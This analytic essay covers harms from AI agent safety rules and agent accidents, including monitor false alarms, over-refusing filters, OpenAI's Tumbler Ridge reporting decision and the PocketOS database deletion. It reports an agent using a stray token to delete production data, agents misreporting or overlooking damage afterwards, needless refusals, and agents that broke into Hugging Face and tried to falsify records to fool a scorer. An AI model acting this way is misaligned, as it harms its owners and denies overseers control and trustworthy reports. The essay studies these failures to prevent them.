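Safety rules for agents can do harm that has no equivalent in a chatbot. For example, an agent might pay $400 to a small hotel by bank transfer before submitting the form that reserves the room. If a monitor raises a false alarm and halts the run between those two steps, the customer has paid for a room that was never reserved.

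The agent followed the customer's instructions, and the monitor raised a false alarm, as its developers knew it sometimes would. The loss came from the provider's decision to halt a run as soon as the monitor raised an alarm, whatever the agent was doing. Checking the run before the payment would have protected the customer at least as well, and a false alarm would then have caused a delay of a few minutes. The provider should therefore cover the loss, unless the deployer chose when the monitor could interrupt, in which case the deployer should cover it.

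If the alarm was correct because hidden text on a web page had made the agent send the money to a criminal, the attacker caused the loss, and the halt may have prevented a second payment. The alarm could also be correct even though the hotel was genuine, if the agent came under attack while it was also arranging a rental car. In that case, the halt still left a half-finished booking, and the provider should help the customer complete or cancel it.

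False alarms can tie up large sums of customers' money. If a monitor raises 10,000 false alarms a day, every alarm halts a run, and 2% of the halts fall between a payment and a booking, 200 customers a day will each have paid $400 without getting a booking, or $80,000 in total. The monitor's accuracy figures would not show how much money was tied up.

Database engineers avoid a similar problem with transactions, which are groups of steps that either all take effect or all fail. An agent that deals with an airline, a hotel and a bank cannot get the same guarantee, but a provider can approximate it. Hotels can place a hold on a card and collect the money only after confirming the room. The provider can put its checks before payments, mark where a run can safely stop, and have a separate program undo the earlier steps. The agent should not undo them itself if an attacker may have hijacked it.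 The deployer should help choose the stopping points, because it knows how its bookings work.

When nobody can undo a step, the customer needs to know what the agent has completed. Someone who sees only "session ended" may book the same hotel again and pay twice. An immediate halt is still right when the agent's next action would do more harm than leaving the task unfinished, such as when it is about to delete a company's files.

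### Filters and bans that hit the wrong people

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to look for ways past the shop's login page. The provider's filter blocks the request because it resembles an attack, so a flaw in the page goes unfixed. A month later, a criminal finds the flaw with a different model and steals customers' card details. The filter has left these customers exposed, even though they have never dealt with the provider.

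Medical filters can also cause harm. A patient has just swallowed a bottle of painkillers, for example, and a hospital pharmacist may ask how much is dangerous. A filter that blocks every question about overdoses might protect some people in a crisis, but it would delay the pharmacist's answer.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that a model that puts too much weight on avoiding harm may withhold information even when the request is harmless. It trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give safe, helpful answers to ambiguous requests instead of refusing, and reported 45% fewer unnecessary refusals with strong safeguards still in place. If so, many of the earlier refusals had protected nobody. The figure is given without a baseline, so it could mean a fall from 20 unnecessary refusals per 100 requests to 11, or from 20 per 100,000 to 11.

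A wrongful ban does more damage to a customer who runs agents than to one who only chats. If a provider wrongly closes a travel company's account on a Friday evening, hundreds of travellers with cancelled flights may spend the weekend without an agent to rebook them, even though the provider never suspected them of anything.

A provider that doubts its safeguards can also withhold a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety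 concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had led to the delay.

The pause is itself a rule that may cause harm. For example, a hospital's security staff could have used a stronger model to find a flaw before an attacker did. Amodei acknowledges that holding AI back has downsides, and the same essay calls stopping its development "both infeasible and undesirable". Still, the pause is probably less harmful than releasing a stronger model before the safeguards are ready. The pause is also easy to end, whereas nobody can undo an attack that a released model has helped with. Giving vetted professionals early access would reduce the harm to the people with the most to lose from waiting.

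### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who, over several days, had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI's rule was to report a user only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided the conversations did not meet this threshold, and it banned the account without calling the police.

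On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured at least 25, and was found dead at the school. OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, and added that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today (O'Leary, 2026). In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town (Fortune, 2026).

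British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province asserts that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

Whether this was policy-induced harm depends first on whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The company says it did. The lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. If the conversations met the rule's threshold, the leaders misapplied the rule, and rewriting it would not have fixed the problem. Failing to detect the second account was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI already had a system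 meant to catch banned users who returned.

It is also uncertain whether another rule would have saved anyone. O'Leary's letter shows that the newer criteria would have led to a report, but the police already knew the attacker. They had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. One more report, eight months before the attack, might have changed nothing, or it might have persuaded them to keep the guns out of the home permanently.

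Even if a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, OpenAI's threshold for making one did not cause it in the way that an old instruction caused Grok's posts. The definition of policy-induced harm deliberately covers both rules that cause harm and rules that keep a company from preventing it, since its purpose is to find rules worth changing. It is too broad for assigning blame, which also depends on what the company knew, what drawbacks a better rule would have had, and whether the company had taken on the task of preventing the harm. OpenAI could hardly claim to be a bystander after its staff had read the conversations and debated calling the police. On the public evidence, its threshold did not cause the shooting, though a different one might have prevented it.

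### Would a lower threshold protect more people than it harms?

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Suppose that in a given year 80 of them, or one in 10 million, are planning a serious attack and write about it. The table uses invented figures to compare two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
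|---|---|---|
| **Attackers reported to the police** | 20 | 40 |
| **Other people reported** | 800 | 8,000 |
| **Attacks prevented, if the police stop one reported attacker in four** | 5 | 10 |

The lower threshold prevents five more attacks and brings 7,200 more people who were not planning one to the attention of the police, or 1,440 people for each additional attack prevented. It is better overall only if the harm of an attack is more than 1,440 times the average harm of a mistaken report.

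Most people would accept some mistaken reports to prevent a mass shooting if each led only to a polite conversation on the doorstep, but some reports will send armed officers to someone in mental distress. If one mistaken report in 1,440 ended in a death, the lower threshold would lead to about one death for every attack it prevented.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about one such report, raises the worry that people who need help will hide. If 10 of the 40 attackers kept quiet under the lower threshold, that threshold would prevent only 2.5 more attacks than the strict one, with 2,880 mistaken reports for each additional attack prevented. The chatbot would also lose the chance to talk those 10 people out of attacking.

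OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate it would make about 800 a year, close to the total in the strict column. But OpenAI did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, so outsiders cannot tell what share were mistakes.

Referrals can turn out very differently. In Florida, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. The police found that he had also been sending her threatening messages, and arrested him in May 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) that he pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son spent 54 days in custody before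 being released with an electronic bracelet. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies the farmer's guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The officer who read the Florida records also saw only one side of the conversation. A reply such as "yes, tonight" can be alarming or innocent depending on the question, so a provider that reports somebody should include both sides. This would protect innocent users and help the police recognise real threats.

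The companies mostly set these thresholds themselves. AppSo notes that US law lets platforms voluntarily disclose users' data in an emergency but does not require specific safety standards. A somewhat lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in June 2025 is defensible if trained people review every case first. Automatic reports to the police would be much harder to defend, because even accurate monitors raise mostly false alarms when what they are looking for is rare.

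A company can also take steps short of calling the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. In April OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user may need support. These steps do less damage than a call to the police when the company is wrong about a user, though a paused account would probably not have stopped the attacker in Tumbler Ridge.

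### Treating a rule as part of the product

A one-sentence edit to a system prompt can change millions of runs, so it should get the same review as new code. One person should propose the change and another should approve it after testing it on the kinds of run it is most likely to affect. The reviewers should include people the rule might obstruct, which for a new filter could mean security researchers and pharmacists. Nobody should be able to skip the review. In May 2025, after Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans, xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the chatbot.

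The provider should then introduce the rule gradually. If it takes three days to notice a problem, a rule that applies to 5% of users during those days will affect 95% fewer people than one that applies to everyone. This only works if the company measures something that would reveal the problem. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it learned mainly whether they liked the model. For a booking agent, refund requests and disputed charges would be more informative than ratings. The provider could also apply a new rule first to actions that the customer can reverse.

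After the release, the provider should measure how often the rule affects the wrong people. Staff who do not know the reasons for the original decisions could review a random sample of 300 bans. If they find 12 mistakes, the error rate is about 4%, and probably between 2% and 7%. A similar sample of blocked requests would show how much honest work a filter stops. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including the number of account bans.

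Appeals catch some of the mistakes that a sample misses. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that people can appeal enforcement decisions and that OpenAI reviews those appeals. A fair appeal needs a stated reason for the ban, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, and a deadline. The travel company with stranded customers needs an answer within hours. Until it decides, the provider could let the travel company's agents finish or cancel existing bookings but not start new ones, unless the existing bookings are the suspected fraud. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful bans, because many innocent people will switch to another provider instead of appealing.

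Finally, the company needs a way to reverse the rule. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, but switching back to it took about a day. A change to the system prompt had reduced the harm sooner, so quick changes to instructions can fix harm as well as cause it. A provider should keep earlier versions of its prompts, filters and thresholds ready. It cannot withdraw a police report after officers have arrived at someone's home, so it should check decisions of that kind more carefully beforehand.

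When a provider changes a rule, it may also need to review old cases. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its referral criteria "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the attack. The letter does not mention any search through earlier bans for accounts that the new criteria would cover. Such a search might have led someone to review the June account again.

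### If every rule harms someone

A sceptic could object that any rule a provider writes will harm somebody. A $600 spending limit hinders thieves, but it also blocks a traveller who needs a $900 flight tonight. If every rule causes policy-induced harm, the term seems useless, and a provider that took it seriously could never enforce anything.

But the definition calls for comparing a rule with an alternative, and the result differs between the two cases. Checking a run before the payment protects customers just as well as halting it afterwards and strands fewer of them, so a provider has little excuse for halting runs after the payment instead. With the police threshold, protecting one group exposes another, and the company has to choose between them. It doesn't owe people a rule that never hurts anyone, but it should count those who would lose out before it decides, and it owes them an explanation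 and a way to appeal.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because almost any rule looks foolish after a disaster. A fair review has to consider what the company knew at the time. OpenAI's testers had expressed unease about GPT-4o before its release, and its employees had argued about the Canadian account eight months before the shooting. These concerns do not prove that either decision was unreasonable, because large companies receive many warnings, and most of those that come to nothing never become public. A provider could record each serious internal objection and what happened afterwards, and after a year or two it would know how often these objections had been justified.

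Careful review also takes time, and a provider may have only hours to respond when criminals start using a new trick against its agents. The provider should be free to impose an emergency rule at once, as long as the rule expires after, say, 72 hours unless somebody reviews and renews it. An expiry date would also make it less likely that an old instruction stays in the code until an update reactivates it.

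## Accidents in customers' hands and who is responsible

An agent causes an accident when it harms its own user or deployer without anyone intending it. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) describes one. William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He later recovered the files through Dropbox.

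Baude had not broken a usage policy, and Anthropic's rules did not require Claude to delete his notes. Banning users or rewriting rules therefore does little to prevent such accidents. Limiting what an agent can damage and making the damage reversible help more, and several companies usually have a chance to do so.

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) formally defines a closely related idea. The owner is whoever deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and is responsible for what it does. The agent causes owner-harm if the situation after it acts is worth less to the owner than the situation before, and at least one of its actions helped to cause the change. The paper lists eight categories of owner-harm, including the destruction of assets and "unauthorized autonomy", in which an agent takes a consequential step without the human confirmation it needed.

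Owner-harm includes cases in which an attacker hijacks the agent, which are not accidents. It also excludes some accidents, because it compares the result with the starting point rather than with what a careful agent would have achieved. If an agent pays $100 too much for a hotel room but the customer is still better off than with no room, the formula counts no harm.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

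PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. Later reports conflict on the details, so the best evidence comes from the people involved. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the deletion.

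According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It needed an API token, a code that lets software give Railway instructions, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production data within nine seconds.

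On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The missing data still existed, however. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but according to the company's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Crane had alerted Railway's leaders within ten minutes, yet more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway needed 30 minutes to recover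 the data once he and its chief executive were in touch. Much of the harm seems to have come from slow support.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that Railway "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". These narrower tokens cover less of a customer's system, but he does not say they allow fewer kinds of action. So even a project token might have let the agent delete the volume if the token covered the production environment.

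Crane also published the agent's explanation, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had violated every principle it was given. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed the agent's reaction, the agent gave a false account in 11% and carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68%.

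### What each company could have stopped

Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. A week after the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) announced a 48-hour undo period for the API too. If the API had offered this in April, Crane would probably have lost only minutes.

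Cursor's software ran the agent's command, so Cursor had the last chance to stop it before it reached Railway. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He does not say in his post whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either.

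Zhong and colleagues compared six coding tools and found that Cursor had no default rules for filtering shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, while three of the others had more than 100 each. More rules might not have helped much, because an agent that cannot use the usual delete command can write a short program to do the same thing. Written instructions are also unreliable. In 38 of the 290 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's input when the tool condensed a long session.

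In March 2026, a month before the PocketOS incident, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The article also warned of agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. Both descriptions fit what happened at PocketOS. The transcript of the PocketOS run would have shown that nobody had asked for a deletion, though perhaps not that the volume held live data. Anthropic had built a check against such behaviour, but it was part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was using Cursor.

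PocketOS controlled its own machines and could have kept the token where the agent could not read it. It could also have kept a recent copy of its data with another company. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, which is believable. The lack of a separate backup is harder to excuse because Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane reasonably complains that customers were unlikely to notice this.

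### A deleted season in Sweden, and how cases get counted

In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere, after a production company gave it access to its server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed this account from the newspaper Aftonbladet, which cited unnamed sources.

The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found no AI involvement. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that someone deleted the show by mistake and a backup failed, and *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the same explanation. The raw footage survived, so editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. Unless better evidence appears, the case should not count as an agent accident. It still resembles PocketOS in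 that a working backup would have prevented the loss, whoever did the deleting. That is a good reason to fund backups before funding work on predicting what agents will do.

A database of AI accidents could easily have included the Swedish case during its first days in the news. The AI Incident Database builds its PocketOS entry from press articles. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions the loss of all backups but not the recovery. Later accounts can add errors too. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud, which contradicts the accounts of both Crane and Railway.

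Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports more carefully, removing duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction. Only 158 describe confirmed harm. The others are demonstrations of attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Because 205 of the reports come from public issue pages on GitHub, the collection over-represents programmers who file reports and tools that have such pages. Claude Code appears most often, in 97 reports, but nobody can tell which tool is the most dangerous without knowing how much people used each one. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. That figure may be too high for accidents overall, because people are less likely to report losing a file they restored in a minute.

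Companies' own counts have similar problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with automated approval. Anthropic took these sessions from those its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often accidents happen overall. Comparing manual with automated approval is also uncertain, since developers may choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

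### Why people stop reading confirmation requests

Crane's first demand was that destroying data should require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply. This makes sense for deleting a database, but users who are asked about every command soon get into the habit of clicking "approve". Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%.

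If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Planting a dangerous request is a better test of whether reviewers are careful. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

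The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify making automated approval the default. Engineers guarding their own production systems may well do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with older research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated.

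The volume of requests helps to explain this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. Answering them at 15 seconds each would take three hours. When OpenAI gave the job to a second agent, that agent approved 713 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases, so a person had to deal with only three.

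The wording of approval requests also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most requests in commercial tools show only a raw command on a single line. When Claude Code presents a plan instead, users reject it 39% of the time. Some surely reject it just because they want a different plan, but they are at least reading it.

Tired users also switch permission requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit,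 fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. One developer interviewed for the paper refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach.

Automated approval also fails sometimes. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

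A sensible tool would check routine commands automatically and ask for a person's approval only when an action cannot be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could recover from an action. At PocketOS, a useful request would have said something like "This deletes the live customer database" and gone to someone's phone, where the agent could not answer it. An undo period is better still, because it also protects a person who approves by mistake. It cannot reverse a password leak or a bank transfer, so actions that risk either need confirmation beforehand.

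### Duties by party

The table divides the work among four parties. At PocketOS these were Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself.

| | Model provider | Maker of the tool | Cloud host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | Train the model not to use credentials it happens to find | Keep credentials that the task does not need out of the agent's reach | Offer tokens limited to one kind of action and one environment | Grant only what the task needs |
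| **Confirmation before irreversible actions** | Train the model to ask when a request does not clearly cover the action | Hold the command and show what it would destroy | Seek approval through a channel the agent cannot use | Choose someone who will read the requests |
| **Backups** | None, unless it also stores the customer's data | Save a copy of files before the agent changes them | Store backups apart from the data and delay deletions | Keep a copy with another company and practise restoring it |
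| **Real-time checks** | Look for known patterns in the model's output and offer the check to tool makers | Compare each command with what the user asked for | Question the deletion of a volume that is in use | Set stricter limits for production systems |
| **Logs** | Keep the run, if the contract allows it | Record every command and approval | Record which token made each request | Keep the instructions and rules given to the agent |
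| **Support after the event** | Explain the model's behaviour and warn other tool makers | Help reconstruct the run | Say quickly whether recovery is possible | Revoke the token and help its own customers |

A company that fills several roles takes on the duties of each. For example, Anthropic supplies both the model and the tool in Claude Code, so it cannot blame a separate tool maker when something goes wrong. A single professional such as Baude cannot do everything listed in the customer's column, so a provider that sells agents to the public should make safe settings the default and save copies of files automatically.

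Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does the latter. It holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and can undo individual steps. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agent needed fewer interactions with the user than in the ordinary set-up and succeeded at the same rate. But the file system protects files on the user's own machine, so it would not have saved a database at Railway.

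### Who should bear the loss

One argument for making the deployer pay is that it chose the permissions. PocketOS chose to use an agent, let it work near a powerful token and relied on one company for both its data and its backups. Bearing the loss also gives a customer a reason to be careful, but it can only guard against dangers it knows about. Crane had paid for a leading model and written safety rules for his project, and he told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Railway conceded in its own account that its token choices were unclear.

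A competing view holds the provider more responsible because it sees the same failure across many customers. A rental-software company may see an agent search for tokens once, while Anthropic had recorded that behaviour in an incident log before the PocketOS deletion. On this view, a provider that knows about the behaviour should train the model against it and warn the companies that build on the model.

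Whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that only the deployer knows. Zhang and Jiang point out that forwarding an email to an outside address is fine for one owner and a leak for another. Their safety system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a test of requests for criminal help, but only 4 of 27 attacks aimed at the agent's owner. They attribute the gap to rules written for particular tools, and the 27 cases were attacks rather than accidents. Still, a provider that is good at blocking criminal requests may be giving its customers little protection from their own agents.

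Under the third position, whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost bears the loss. Suppose a host has 10,000 customers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per customer a year. The host could add an undo period for $20,000 a year, or $2 per customer, while each customer would need to spend $360 a year on a second backup service to get the same protection. The host should therefore add the undo period, and making it pay for accidents would give it a reason to.

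This is the most convincing of the three positions, and in the PocketOS case it places responsibility first on Railway. The other parties should still share responsibility, because one cheap precaution rarely covers every accident. The second backup would also protect the customer if the host went bankrupt or an employee deleted the wrong file. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports and the tool around it to 218, so both contributed to at least 96. Shavit's proposal to assign practices to each party in advance suits such cases, because no single party is at fault.

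### What contracts and European law provide

In practice, who pays often depends on the contract. Software companies commonly limit their liability, in many cases to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a customer who pays $200 a month and loses $40,000 can recover at most $2,400. A small company has little power to negotiate this. It may also have no contractual claim against the model provider, because its agreement is with the tool maker. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

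The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and it counts a company as a provider if it builds a system on another company's model and offers it under its own name. If the Act applied to PocketOS, Anthropic would be the provider of a general-purpose model and would have to give documentation to companies that build on it. Cursor would be the provider of the system, and PocketOS would be the deployer.

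The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Deployers of such systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A coding agent at a rental-software company would probably not count as high-risk, so few of these duties would have applied to the PocketOS deletion.

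Critics have good reasons to think this division suits agents badly. The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. The same tool may correct a spelling mistake and later delete a server. The division also has no obvious place for a company like Railway, which neither supplied nor used the AI but had the best chance to prevent the loss. A duty of human oversight achieves little if the overseer approves 97% of requests without reading them. *Regulating AI Agents* also objects that periodic reports cannot keep up with changing behaviour.

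The Act was arguably never meant to settle who pays for a lost database. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer, since it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover PocketOS's reservations or Baude's lecture notes, even if the losses had occurred in Europe.

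### Where a provider's control ends

A provider can fulfil its duties only where it has some control. With a tool like Cursor, the model usually runs on a provider's servers while the commands run on the customer's computer. The provider can refuse to produce a command, but it cannot undo one that the computer has already carried out. The customer can also loosen the tool's settings, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

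A provider has even less control when a cloud company resells its model. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on most of its own subscriptions. It left the feature optional for customers who reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and said it would work with those companies on changing the default. Two customers could thus run the same model with different protection. The reseller may also hold the logs, so the provider might learn of an accident only if the reseller or customer reports it. The provider should specify in the resale contract which checks are on by default, who keeps the logs and who responds when a customer's database goes missing.

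Some customers run a model entirely on their own machines. A licence can require them to install updates and report accidents, but the provider may have trouble verifying that they comply. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control after release. The AI Act also exempts developers of many openly published models from some of its documentation duties.

Before publishing an open model, its developer can still train it not to use stray credentials, describe the failures observed so far, and prepare safety software to release alongside the weights. OpenAI has released the code of the agent that reviews its coding agents' actions, which other developers could adapt. Anyone can remove such a check, but people who want to protect their own files have little reason to. Accidents with open models are therefore easier to address than misuse, provided the safe configuration is also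 the easiest one to install. After release, most of the remaining duties fall to the company that runs the model and the host that stores the data. An undo period at the host works the same way whichever model sent the command.

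## Responding to an incident

After an agent has deleted a database or paid a stranger, staff have to decide whether to stop it, what to save and when to let it run again. The hardest of these decisions often come before anyone is harmed, when staff are not sure whether there is an incident.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD counts only events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard" (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

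A comparison by Sidhu and colleagues shows that legal definitions are narrower. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most capable models, defines a "critical safety incident" mostly as actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's definition.

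The Hugging Face case shows how much the choice of definition matters. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages and using the internet without permission during training, and in July, agents being tested broke into Hugging Face.

| Definition | Do near misses count? | Messages and internet use in May | Break-in in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Incident Database** | Yes | Arguably an incident | An incident |
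| **OECD** | Only as hazards | Probably a hazard | An incident |
| **EU, "serious incident"** | No | Probably not | Only if the harm was serious enough |
| **California, "critical safety incident"** | Only for some deception of the developer | Probably not | Doubtful, since nobody died or was injured |

California's deception clause is the hardest to apply. The agents in July worked on ways to falsify their own records, but to fool an automated scorer. The clause also excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but the July evaluation tested hacking.

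Early labels, whether assigned by people or programs, can also be wrong in the details. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, classes the break-in as an incident and says that no customer data was stolen. But OpenAI's August technical report says that an agent downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

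Legal definitions of an incident determine what a company must report to the authorities, so legislators have reason to keep them narrow. A company needs a wider definition for its own use. If OpenAI's staff had waited for clear harm to an outsider, they would have had little reason to open an incident before July. To avoid waiting for harm, aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

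The drawback is the number of incidents, since agents in a hacking test constantly try forbidden things. A workable rule would be to open an incident whenever an agent reaches something outside the limits of its task, even if it does no damage. The company should also link related events, because if it files each one separately, it may mistake one serious pattern for several minor incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list how to decide when one incident ends and another begins as an open problem.

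### Triage and the power to stop

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods of cybersecurity teams for companies whose released models turn out to be dangerous. The process it describes begins before any incident, with a written plan that sets out which events require action and who decides.

Triage is the first sorting of alarms. Suppose a monitor flags a booking agent for making 400 card payments in a minute. The payments could be fraudulent, or the monitor could have counted each one 40 times. The alarm could also be a "benign positive", meaning that it is accurate but the company has approved the activity, for example as part of a travel company's test of its payment system. Benign positives need particular care with agents, because an agent in a legitimate test can still do things that nobody approved.

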